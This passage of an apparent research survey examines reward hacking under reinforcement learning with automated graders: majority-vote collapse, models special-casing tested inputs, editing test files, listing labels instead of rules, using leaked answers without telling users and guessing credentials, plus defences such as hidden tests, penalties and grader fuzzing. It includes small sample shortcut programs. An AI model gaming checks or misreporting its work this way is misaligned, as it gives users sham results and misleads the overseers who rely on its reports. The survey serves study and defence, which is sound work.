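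Careful tuning seems to delay collapse rather than prevent it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Accuracy eventually fell in nearly all settings. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

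The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition, much as the direct likelihood bonus did in instruction following. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, possibly because it scores only the final answer, not the wording.

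### Correct working with a wrong answer

A model can collapse without losing the ability to solve the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

One question was how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a mole fraction of 0.0348. At step 846, the model correctly calculated 0.2 moles, multiplied by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0. As with the filler replies in instruction following, a check for identical responses would miss this failure unless it compared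 the final answers separately.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had already pointed out that a model could fool majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Its alternative reward measures how probable each sampled final answer is after each reasoning step, and favours solutions whose steps consistently point to their own answer. This could penalise a solution that works towards 68.4 and then answers 0, but only while another sample answers 68.4. Once every sample answers 0, the method has no other answer to compare it with.

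### Why the model gives every question the same answer

Shafayat and colleagues argue that collapse is natural because a model that always gives the same response earns the maximum reward. But as with other blind rewards, many other policies also earn the maximum, including one that gets every question right.

The Lean compiler accepts "False := sorry" from the first step, whereas a majority vote rewards "1" only on questions where "1" is already the most common answer. For the constant answer to spread, something has to make "1" the most common answer on more questions.

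Shafayat and colleagues suggest that agreeing is easier to learn than solving hard problems. A stock answer is also more likely to win on a hard question, because if the 32 answers are widely scattered, three or four votes may be enough. In support of the suggestion, the team found no collapse after three passes of training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They got the same result whether they chose the questions by true accuracy or by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no labels. However, the average reward soon settled at about 0.9, so the model may have avoided collapse partly because it had little left to learn. The researchers expect that longer training could still cause collapse.

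Another possible cause of the collapse to "1" is a wrong initial majority, which voting reinforces as readily as a right one. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 questions, using a related confidence reward, only three changed between right and wrong. Reinforcing the initial majority can entrench mistakes, but it would leave each question with its own fixed answer. The proof by He and colleagues that voting converges on the initial majority assumes that this majority never changes, whereas a collapse to "1" requires it to change on nearly every question.

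### How shared parameters spread one answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for that change. The theory considers N questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The model's leaning on question i is

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i is a parameter that affects only that question, v is one that affects them all, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. A positive z_i favours A, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)). In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a particular number. If the grader takes three samples per question, the vote pushes the leaning by an average of

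F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This push is always towards the current favourite, but it fades as the samples become unanimous. Over many updates, the leaning changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The first term strengthens the favourite on question i. It gets weaker as N grows because each question receives a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all the questions together, and it does not shrink with N because every question contributes to it.

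If half the questions lean towards A and half equally towards B, their pushes cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards A, questions that favour A become a little more one-sided and those that favour B become more evenly split. When the favoured answers have a probability below about 79%, this strengthens the pushes towards A and weakens those towards B, so v moves further towards A. Above 79% the effect reverses, because the more one-sided questions push less, and a small imbalance disappears.

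The outcome therefore depends on whether the questions settle on their own answers before the shared preference takes over. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when

λ²N · ln(F*/F(a)) ≈ 2.6,

where a is the initial strength of the leanings and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. With an invented λ of 0.1, favourites that start at 62% collapse with about 500 questions, and favourites that start at 73% need about 4,500. Favourites that start above 79% should not collapse at any N.

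This accounts for several findings that the other explanations do not. Ding cites a result from He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 AIME 2024 questions and saw no loss of accuracy, although the model settled on a single answer to nearly every question. High initial agreement can explain why the easy third of DAPO was safe, but size cannot, because that third still has about 5,800 problems.

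Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The initial measurements could not capture how the network's internal connections between questions changed during training. Nobody has run a comparable test on a large language model, where λ is not known in advance.

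In a related example from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model settled on the same letter for most of them. Although 64 questions is far fewer than 512, the shared effect was probably strong because a preference for one letter can affect every answer directly.

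The gains from voting also depend on the starting model. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues with 1,024 training problems, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model kept its gains. Llama 3.2 3B began to benefit from voting in mathematics after training on 43,500 worked examples with full reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

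None of this explains why accuracy rises so far before collapse, even though many votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the rise to how questions combine within an update. They took the same sampled responses from five models, scored them once by majority vote and once against the true answers, and compared the resulting parameter updates. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error.

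At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question, and other questions accounted for the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wrong majority answers push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct ones reinforce habits that are useful on many questions.

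To test this explanation, the researchers reversed some of the correct rewards. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they applied the same rule to every question, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base matched the update from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and negative values mean partly opposite. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

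| Share of rewards reversed | Random choice | Shared rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

So the pattern of errors mattered much more than their number. This fits Ding's account of collapse, in which the model grows to prefer "1". All the questions share that error, so a larger batch does not cancel it. Early in training, most wrong votes are specific to their questions and do little harm.

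The benefit also extended to questions outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base initially had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training with majority-vote rewards on other problems, it had a correct majority on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained a model on single questions with mostly wrong self-generated rewards, its answers to two unseen questions went from wrong to right.

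Training on true answers still did better in the end. On all of MATH-500, the majority answer from 64 samples was correct 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of voting and 84.5% after 20 steps with true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model and analysed it only up to step 20, long before the collapses on DAPO. Even over nine of those steps, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

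To prevent collapse, Shafayat and colleagues tried taking the votes from the original model and keeping those labels fixed. Training then remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary voting. Fixed labels work like an imperfect answer key. An answer of "1" earns a reward only where the original model's majority answer was "1", so a growing preference for "1" cannot change the labels. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model provided much less of the correct update than fresh votes did, although they were nearly as accurate. Fixed labels may therefore protect against collapse but lose some useful training signal.

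### Rewarding less common answers

Hwang and Hwang reward disagreement as well as agreement by giving each sample a bonus of c · log(G/n), where G is the number of samples, n is how many of them share its answer and c is the strength of the bonus. They define collapse as one answer making up at least 95% of the samples for a question. That answer can differ between questions, so their definition is broader than giving the same answer to every question.

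The required strength, c, can be calculated from a group that has nearly collapsed to one answer. If seven of eight samples agree, the reward is 1 + c · log(8/7) for each of the seven and c · log 8 for the eighth. The eighth sample's reward is larger when c · log 7 is greater than 1, or when c is above 0.514.

This threshold applies if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the near-collapsed group, that deviation is only 0.33, so the division roughly triples the advantage of agreeing. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up this way, so it has to be two to three times as strong.

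The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems. The model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the measured problems collapsed. With c at 0.6, less than 2% collapsed when the bonus was applied before the division, but 62% to 77% did when it was applied after. In the multiple-choice test, a bonus above the predicted threshold also prevented collapse in every run that started from varied answers.

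Some common adjustments help much less. In Hwang and Hwang's analysis, a higher sampling temperature changes the speed of collapse but does not prevent it. A KL penalty can help if it is strong enough, but the usual coefficient of 0.001 is far too small. Shafayat and colleagues used that coefficient in the runs that collapsed.

The bonus preserved variety but lost most of ordinary voting's improvement in single-attempt accuracy. With the bonus, the model solved 71.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.1% after ordinary voting. On a single attempt, it solved 36.5%, compared with 48.1% after ordinary voting and 35.4% before training. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both lower than the untrained model's 60.3%.

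The bonus also cannot correct a wrong majority. It treats all answers alike, so in the theory for a single question it narrows the gap between them without changing their order. Yang and colleagues instead reduced the weight of questions whose samples had very few distinct answers, and weighted votes by confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three test sets rose from 51.6% with ordinary voting to 53.3%. Training on the true answers to the same test questions gave 78.7%, so most of the gap between ordinary voting and true answers remained.

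To discourage constant answers directly, Ding tried a bonus for varying answers across the questions in a batch. It stopped the small Transformer from drifting towards one answer for everything, but the network then developed another shared pattern, also unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell. A network can easily produce balanced answers across a batch without reading any of the questions.

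## Code tests and rule-finding tasks scored on fixed examples

Unlike a majority vote, which shifts as the model changes, a test suite stays the same throughout training. In a programming task, the task input describes what a program should do. The grader runs the model's program on prepared inputs a₁ to aₙ and compares the results with the expected values b₁ to bₙ. The reward is usually 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise.

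The grader never receives the task description, but each of its tests is a small sample of the behaviour the user asked for. The tests are therefore much harder to pass than a word-count check. For example, a program that sorts a list will almost certainly fail the tests for a program that counts vowels.

The tests often cover a very small sample of the possible inputs. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, and the tests are a random draw from those inputs, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on one input in ten passes three tests 73% of the time, but it passes 105 tests only about one time in 60,000. The formula assumes that nobody tailored the program to the tests, because a program that stores the expected results can pass any number of them.

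### Three ways to pass without solving the problem

Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, and the tests require 2 for "tree" and 0 for "sky". The simplest shortcut is *special-casing*, which means recognising the tested inputs and returning the stored answers:

`return 2 if word == "tree" else 0`

This line passes both tests and is useless for most other words. To write it, the model needs access to the tests or has to guess them.

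A model may also pass by interfering with the check, for example by changing the tests or the way the system compares results. This method doesn't involve vowels and would work on any task. It is the closest programming equivalent of the translator's "False := sorry". It requires either permission to edit the tests or a flaw in the software that runs them.

A program can also solve a narrower problem than the one described. If it counts only lower-case vowels, it passes both tests and handles most words correctly, but it returns 1 for "Apple" instead of 2. This looks like an honest attempt and often is one. The model can pass this way without knowing the tests, as long as they leave out capital letters.

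These shortcuts should spread differently under reinforcement learning. The same method of interfering with the check works on every task in the training set, so every task reinforces it. Special-casing needs different code for each task, but the habit of copying expected results carries over. Narrow solutions carry over much less, since ignoring capital letters in one task doesn't help with leap years in another.

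### Training on a leaky suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* mainly concerns narrow solutions. The study trained models on two versions of 250 MBPP tasks that differed only in the tests. One version used the original tests, and the other used a generated set of about 105 per task. The researcher had fixed the main comparison in advance. Training used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran for 400 steps with each of five random seeds.

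*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger suite but made almost no difference to the models' ability. On held-out tasks, all scored with the larger suite, models trained on the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind those trained on the larger suite. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit the study had set for a harmless effect.

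Most of the wrong programs that earned reward were of kinds the model already wrote. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the fraction that failed the larger suite. This fraction predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training tasks where it was above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The overall share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps. It also stayed flat in 800-step follow-up runs with two other model families, although the data for one of them could not rule out slow growth.

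This stability was not obvious in advance, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false pass, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that the larger suite rejected. These updates did not add up to a habit, probably because the mistakes had little in common. In the largest persistent cluster of errors, all 55 programs that the researcher confirmed as wrong were different. Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern with majority votes, where errors specific to single questions largely cancelled out but errors that followed a shared rule did not.

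The models in this study had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find shortcuts that they could not. A scan of their false passes found no sign of deliberate exploits, so the results are good evidence about narrow solutions but little evidence about special-casing or interference with the check.

### When the model can edit the tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts that work on every task. They used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the tests, and it can change both. The main reward depends on whether the tests pass after the model's changes. A separate program checks the model's expression against the original problem, but its result does not affect training.

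When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to pass without solving the problem. The other six got better at the game, although they could have used the same loophole throughout training. This fits the worked example's point about exploration, that training cannot reinforce an output the model never produces.

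The results changed when the models first learned from examples. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by changing the files. The filter could not remove them because it used the same tests they had bypassed.

After training on these examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed without solving the problem 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85.0% of the time with ordinary random sampling. Qwen3-8B also learned the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. True success fell as the shortcut spread, so the models were losing an ability they already had.

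Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned a particular method from the examples. It almost always changed the tests, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found the loophole without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers tested how much contamination is needed by training three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed the shortcut. The models adopted the shortcut sooner when the share was higher. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a shortcut rate of about 80% at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% shares.

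The same behavior also appeared in ordinary programming tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and kept the rest hidden. A monitor model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The table gives the share flagged among solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | Before training | After examples and reinforcement learning |
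|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

Changing the tests in Countdown thus led to special-casing in HumanEval. The behavior that carried over must be broader than one trick, perhaps a tendency to work from the tests instead of the description. The exact rates are uncertain because the monitor's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, at 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

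### Rates in released models

Such behaviour is hard to measure in released models because a program that passes the tests may be a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests to contradict the description. In one task, it changes a correct expected value from 2 to 3. The models were told to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A program that follows the description cannot pass the changed tests, so the pass rate is the rate of shortcuts.

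GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, when the tests were altered to include a wrong expected value. It passed 54% when they were altered to include two tests that contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the passes into four types: editing the tests, special-casing the tested inputs, changing how the system compares results, and making a function's result depend on earlier calls. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each type in more than 14% of their passes, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. When the test suite had a single wrong value, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tested inputs.

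These models are now more than a year old, and an impossible task is an extreme case. Faithful programs never pass, so the gap in pass rates is as wide as it can be. The figures measure how often a model takes a shortcut when only a shortcut can succeed. Models probably take shortcuts much less often in ordinary work.

Developers have reported lower rates for newer models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model took shortcuts on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, so the instruction reduced shortcuts much more in the newer model.

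Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in reinforcement learning environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. When an answer had leaked into its coding environment, it was about as likely as previous models to use the answer without telling the user, but significantly less likely than Claude Opus 5.

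Anthropic also found that some of its own computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. As in Countdown-Code, the faulty rewards changed what the model did on other tasks, and it showed related behaviour in environments outside the training set. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future runs.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine recent coding models on 20 difficult tasks from large software projects. Gui found that nearly all of them looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui had removed the answers beforehand, so these attempts did not succeed. The test included no GPT models.

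### Rules about trains

Special-casing can occur without a program or a test file. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports it on SLR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 logic problems at 20 levels of difficulty. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short general rule that explains the labels.

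In a tiny example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer, in the notation of logic programming, is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This says that any train T is eastbound if it has a car C and that car is red. Some models instead gave answers like

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This answer only repeats the labels in the problem. The usual verifier checks whether an answer produces the right label for each listed train, so it accepts the list of labels and gives it the same reward as a general rule. Helff and colleagues call this kind of check *extensional verification*.

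Such an answer uses the task input, unlike the one-word chapter "China". The model has to read which trains are eastbound, and the list changes with every problem. The list would usually fail if a grader compared it with the labels from another problem, so the answer would seem to depend on the input as it should. But the model hasn't done the task, which is to work out what the eastbound trains have in common.

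### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues developed *isomorphic perturbation testing* to tell rules from lists. The test copies the problem, giving every train and car a new name but keeping the colours and other attributes the same. It then checks the model's original answer against both versions.

In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels because it mentions no particular train. The list fails because it contains no statement about t1.

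A problem T consists of background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. A one-to-one renaming Φ of the objects turns T into T^Φ = (B^Φ, E⁺^Φ, E⁻^Φ). An answer H passes a problem if H and the background facts together imply every positive example and no negative one. H counts as a shortcut if it passes T but fails T^Φ. The test requires only the model's answer, so outside researchers can apply it to models whose weights and reasoning are private.

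Each model attempted every problem once. The table shows selected results, with the 250 problems at the five highest levels listed as "hard". A problem counts as solved only if the model's answer also passes after renaming.

| Model | Hard problems solved | Shortcuts on hard problems | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
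| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |

The total of 84 is the one that Helff and colleagues give in their text, although their counts by difficulty add up to 83.

Helff and colleagues classify eight of the models they tested as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. None of the eight took a shortcut. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR is also not enough to produce shortcuts, since OLMo 3 took none at either 7 or 32 billion parameters. OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. GPT-5-nano took nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study.

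GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as its reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. Its real solutions to hard problems also rose, from 8% to 23% to 44%. This left fewer hard problems unsolved, but the model took shortcuts on a larger share of them. Among the hard problems it failed to solve properly, it gave a list in about 9% of cases at medium effort and 42% at high effort. One possible reason is that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find that a list would satisfy the stated conditions.

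Some answers gave the list in the form of a rule. GPT-5, for example, wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars, a condition that picks out each eastbound train individually. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. But the task asked for a rule, so a model that could not find one might also write the list this way just to follow the requested format.

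### Two training runs with different verifiers

The released models differ in many ways besides the verifier, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Helff and colleagues therefore used SLR-Bench to train two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of OLMo 3 from before its reinforcement learning. Both runs used the standard OLMo 3 setup for about 500 steps, but one rewarded answers that passed when checked against the original problem, and the other rewarded answers that passed when checked against the renamed one.

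In the run with the ordinary verifier, the researchers also scored the answers after renaming, but didn't use that score for training. The two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum reward was 10. In the run that trained on renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

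This is the strongest evidence in the study because only the verifier differed between the paired runs. It also helps explain the released models. The finished OLMo 3 7B had been through RLVR on other tasks and took no shortcuts on these problems, so the shortcuts in the paired runs came from rewarding lists rather than from reinforcement learning in general. They started late, which suggests that the model rarely produced lists at first and came to rely on them once it became difficult to improve further with real rules.

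All these results come from one benchmark of logic problems about trains, and the training comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern appears in mathematical or causal reasoning.

Renaming also catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". The answer would still be a list of trains, but it would pass the renaming test because renaming doesn't change those attributes. To catch it, a grader would need new trains labelled by the true rule, because a rule that fits only the original trains would probably mislabel some of the new ones.

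### Hiding tests and changing instructions

The simplest defence against special-casing is to hide the tests from the model. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, partly because a model is unlikely to match a wrong expected value it has never seen. Success on the original, solvable tasks also fell. Making the tests read-only instead restored that success and prevented edits. Preventing edits helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mainly edited tests, but models could still special-case.

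Models also took fewer shortcuts when Zhong and colleagues let them stop and flag a faulty task for a human. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's shortcut rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average shortcut rate from 33% to 38%, while success on ordinary tasks rose only from 80% to 83%.

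Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's shortcut rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger project tasks, which most resemble real software work. Language models that monitored for shortcuts also did worse on the project tasks, where they caught 42% to 65% of them, compared with 86% to 89% on the short problems.

### Repairs during training

Khalifa and colleagues compared several repairs on the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned from the contaminated examples. Telling the model not to change the tests quickly suppressed the shortcut but also reduced true success, which fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40% with the milder one. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, telling the model to use the loophole during training and removing that instruction afterwards. True success dropped early in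 training and only partly recovered.

A penalty worked better. An honest pass earned 1, a pass that relied on changed files earned 1 − p, and a failure earned 0. Setting p to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 brought the shortcut rate below 20% while true success kept improving.

Even at p = 0.75, a shortcut earns more than an honest failure. Like the tiny bonus in CALIF, the penalty probably works because GRPO's scaling magnifies even a small reward difference between honest passes and shortcuts in the same group. But if a group contains only shortcuts and honest failures, the shortcuts still get the positive advantage. The penalty therefore depends on the model already being able to solve a fair share of the problems.

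As the penalty in Countdown increased, the rate of special-casing also fell outside the game, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. This supports the view that the shortcut in Countdown had caused much of the special-casing elsewhere. The penalty is easy to apply in Countdown because a false pass always involves a changed file, which a simple file comparison can find, but special-casing in normal programming leaves no changed file to detect.

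Removing the contaminated examples before training worked best. The shortcut rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. The loophole was still there, but this model did not find it. Clean examples are therefore a good first step, although two of the eight original models found the loophole without any examples.

### Stronger tests

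Adding generated tests catches more narrow solutions, but it also rejects some correct programs. In the MBPP comparison, 2,821 programs earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that a rule-based audit with human review initially found real bugs in 68.84% of them. As the researcher found more faults in the extra tests, that figure fell to 47.57%. The other failures had causes such as wrong expected results, inputs that the task did not allow, differences in convention, and time limits.

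Repairing a few test suites may be enough. The 18 worst of the 250 accounted for about half of the false passes, and the audit of 16 solutions per task gives a good idea of which suites need repair before training begins. In the study, replacing the tests made the reward more accurate but improved the model very little, so the main benefit at this scale is a training curve that engineers can trust.

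Extra tests help most when the model cannot see them and they differ from the ones it can see. Such tests catch both narrow solutions and special-casing, because a stored answer for "tree" does not help with "banana". They protect less against interference with the check, since a method that disables the comparison also works on hidden tests. To prevent interference, the system has to run its own copy of the tests in an environment the model cannot change.

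### Fuzzing the verifier

Software engineers often look for faults by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this idea to graders. The method creates answers known to be wrong, scores them with both the grader and a stricter reference version, and lists those that only the grader accepts. Engineers can then fix each fault and run the test again before any training.

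In one demonstration, Ray built a deliberately faulty code grader and gave it 100 wrong programs. The table shows how many it accepted after each repair.

| Grader | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Original, which also accepts the right text printed on screen | 55 |
| Requires the function to return the right value | 26 |
| Also runs hidden tests | 0 |

In a second set of 20 HumanEval-style programs, the faulty grader accepted all 16 wrong ones. The strict version rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct ones.

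Ray also measured how easily a simple search could exploit such faults. With a faulty grader for arithmetic answers, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of the same answers. In a separate test, random trials found an exploit within two attempts 94% of the time. A policy that samples 16 outputs per task would probably find such a fault almost at once.

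In these toy experiments, Ray deliberately inserted the faults and generated the kinds of wrong answers that the strict grader was built to reject, so a result of zero does not rule out other faults. A stricter grader can also reject good answers because of their format. When Ray replayed 100 arithmetic answers through two open-source checkers, *math-verify* accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones, all of which contained the right number but did not present it as a final answer. The other checker accepted none of those but could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for *math-verify*.

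Fuzzing and auditing sampled solutions find different faults. Fuzzing can reveal an exploit that the current model has never produced but might discover later, provided that an engineer thinks to include it. Sampling from the untrained model does not require engineers to anticipate exploits, and it finds the wrong answers that training would reinforce first, but identifying them requires a second, better test suite.

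## Learned reward models and language-model judges that neglect the prompt

Unlike a test suite, a learned reward model or language-model judge receives the whole task input (the prompt), so it could reject a good answer to the wrong question. But it can still make little use of the prompt, and the usual way of training reward models does little to prevent this.

### Learning from pairs of replies

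Developers train a reward model on comparisons. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of the text into a single score, r(x, y). Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that a person prefers y_w is

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

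where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the examples. It is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred reply leads by 2 and 0.02 if it leads by 4.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these gaps can widen even if the model ignores the prompt. There are so many possible replies that a given pair normally appears in the data with only one prompt. Suppose a user asks for a one-line definition of inflation and the annotator prefers the short reply to the long one. The reward model can fit this example by learning to prefer that specific reply over the other, or short replies over long ones. The data doesn't include the same two replies to a request for a full explanation, where the annotator would prefer the long one.

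The two replies in a preference pair rarely differ in relevance, because both answer the same prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that if the preferred reply is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. They also show that when a surface feature and real quality always occur together in the data, training cannot determine which one people prefer.

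The loss also leaves part of the score undetermined. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* that the loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone doesn't change it. A reward model could score every reply to an easy prompt higher than every reply to a hard one and still ignore the prompt when ranking replies to it. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so this variation has no effect on the policy. For training, it matters whether the gap between two replies' scores changes with the prompt.

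### Hiding and swapping the prompt

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They then hid more and more of the context, meaning the earlier conversation and the user's latest message.

| Share of context hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
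| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Hiding 90% of the context lowered accuracy by only 3.52 percentage points. Even with 97% hidden, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

The 90% figure probably overstates the neglect. The team hid the context starting from the beginning, and found that the parts relevant to judging a reply tend to be near the end. In a 500-token conversation, the last 10% is 50 tokens, enough for a complete question. The last 3% is only 15 tokens, so the result at 97% is harder to explain this way.

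Dou and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input. They conclude that the context gets too little, but their figures are ambiguous. The markers at the start and end of the text received 60% to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The context received 5% to 22%, which was at least as much as the reply in most layers. Their case studies are stronger evidence. When they edited a context so that a good reply no longer suited it, the reply still scored relatively high.

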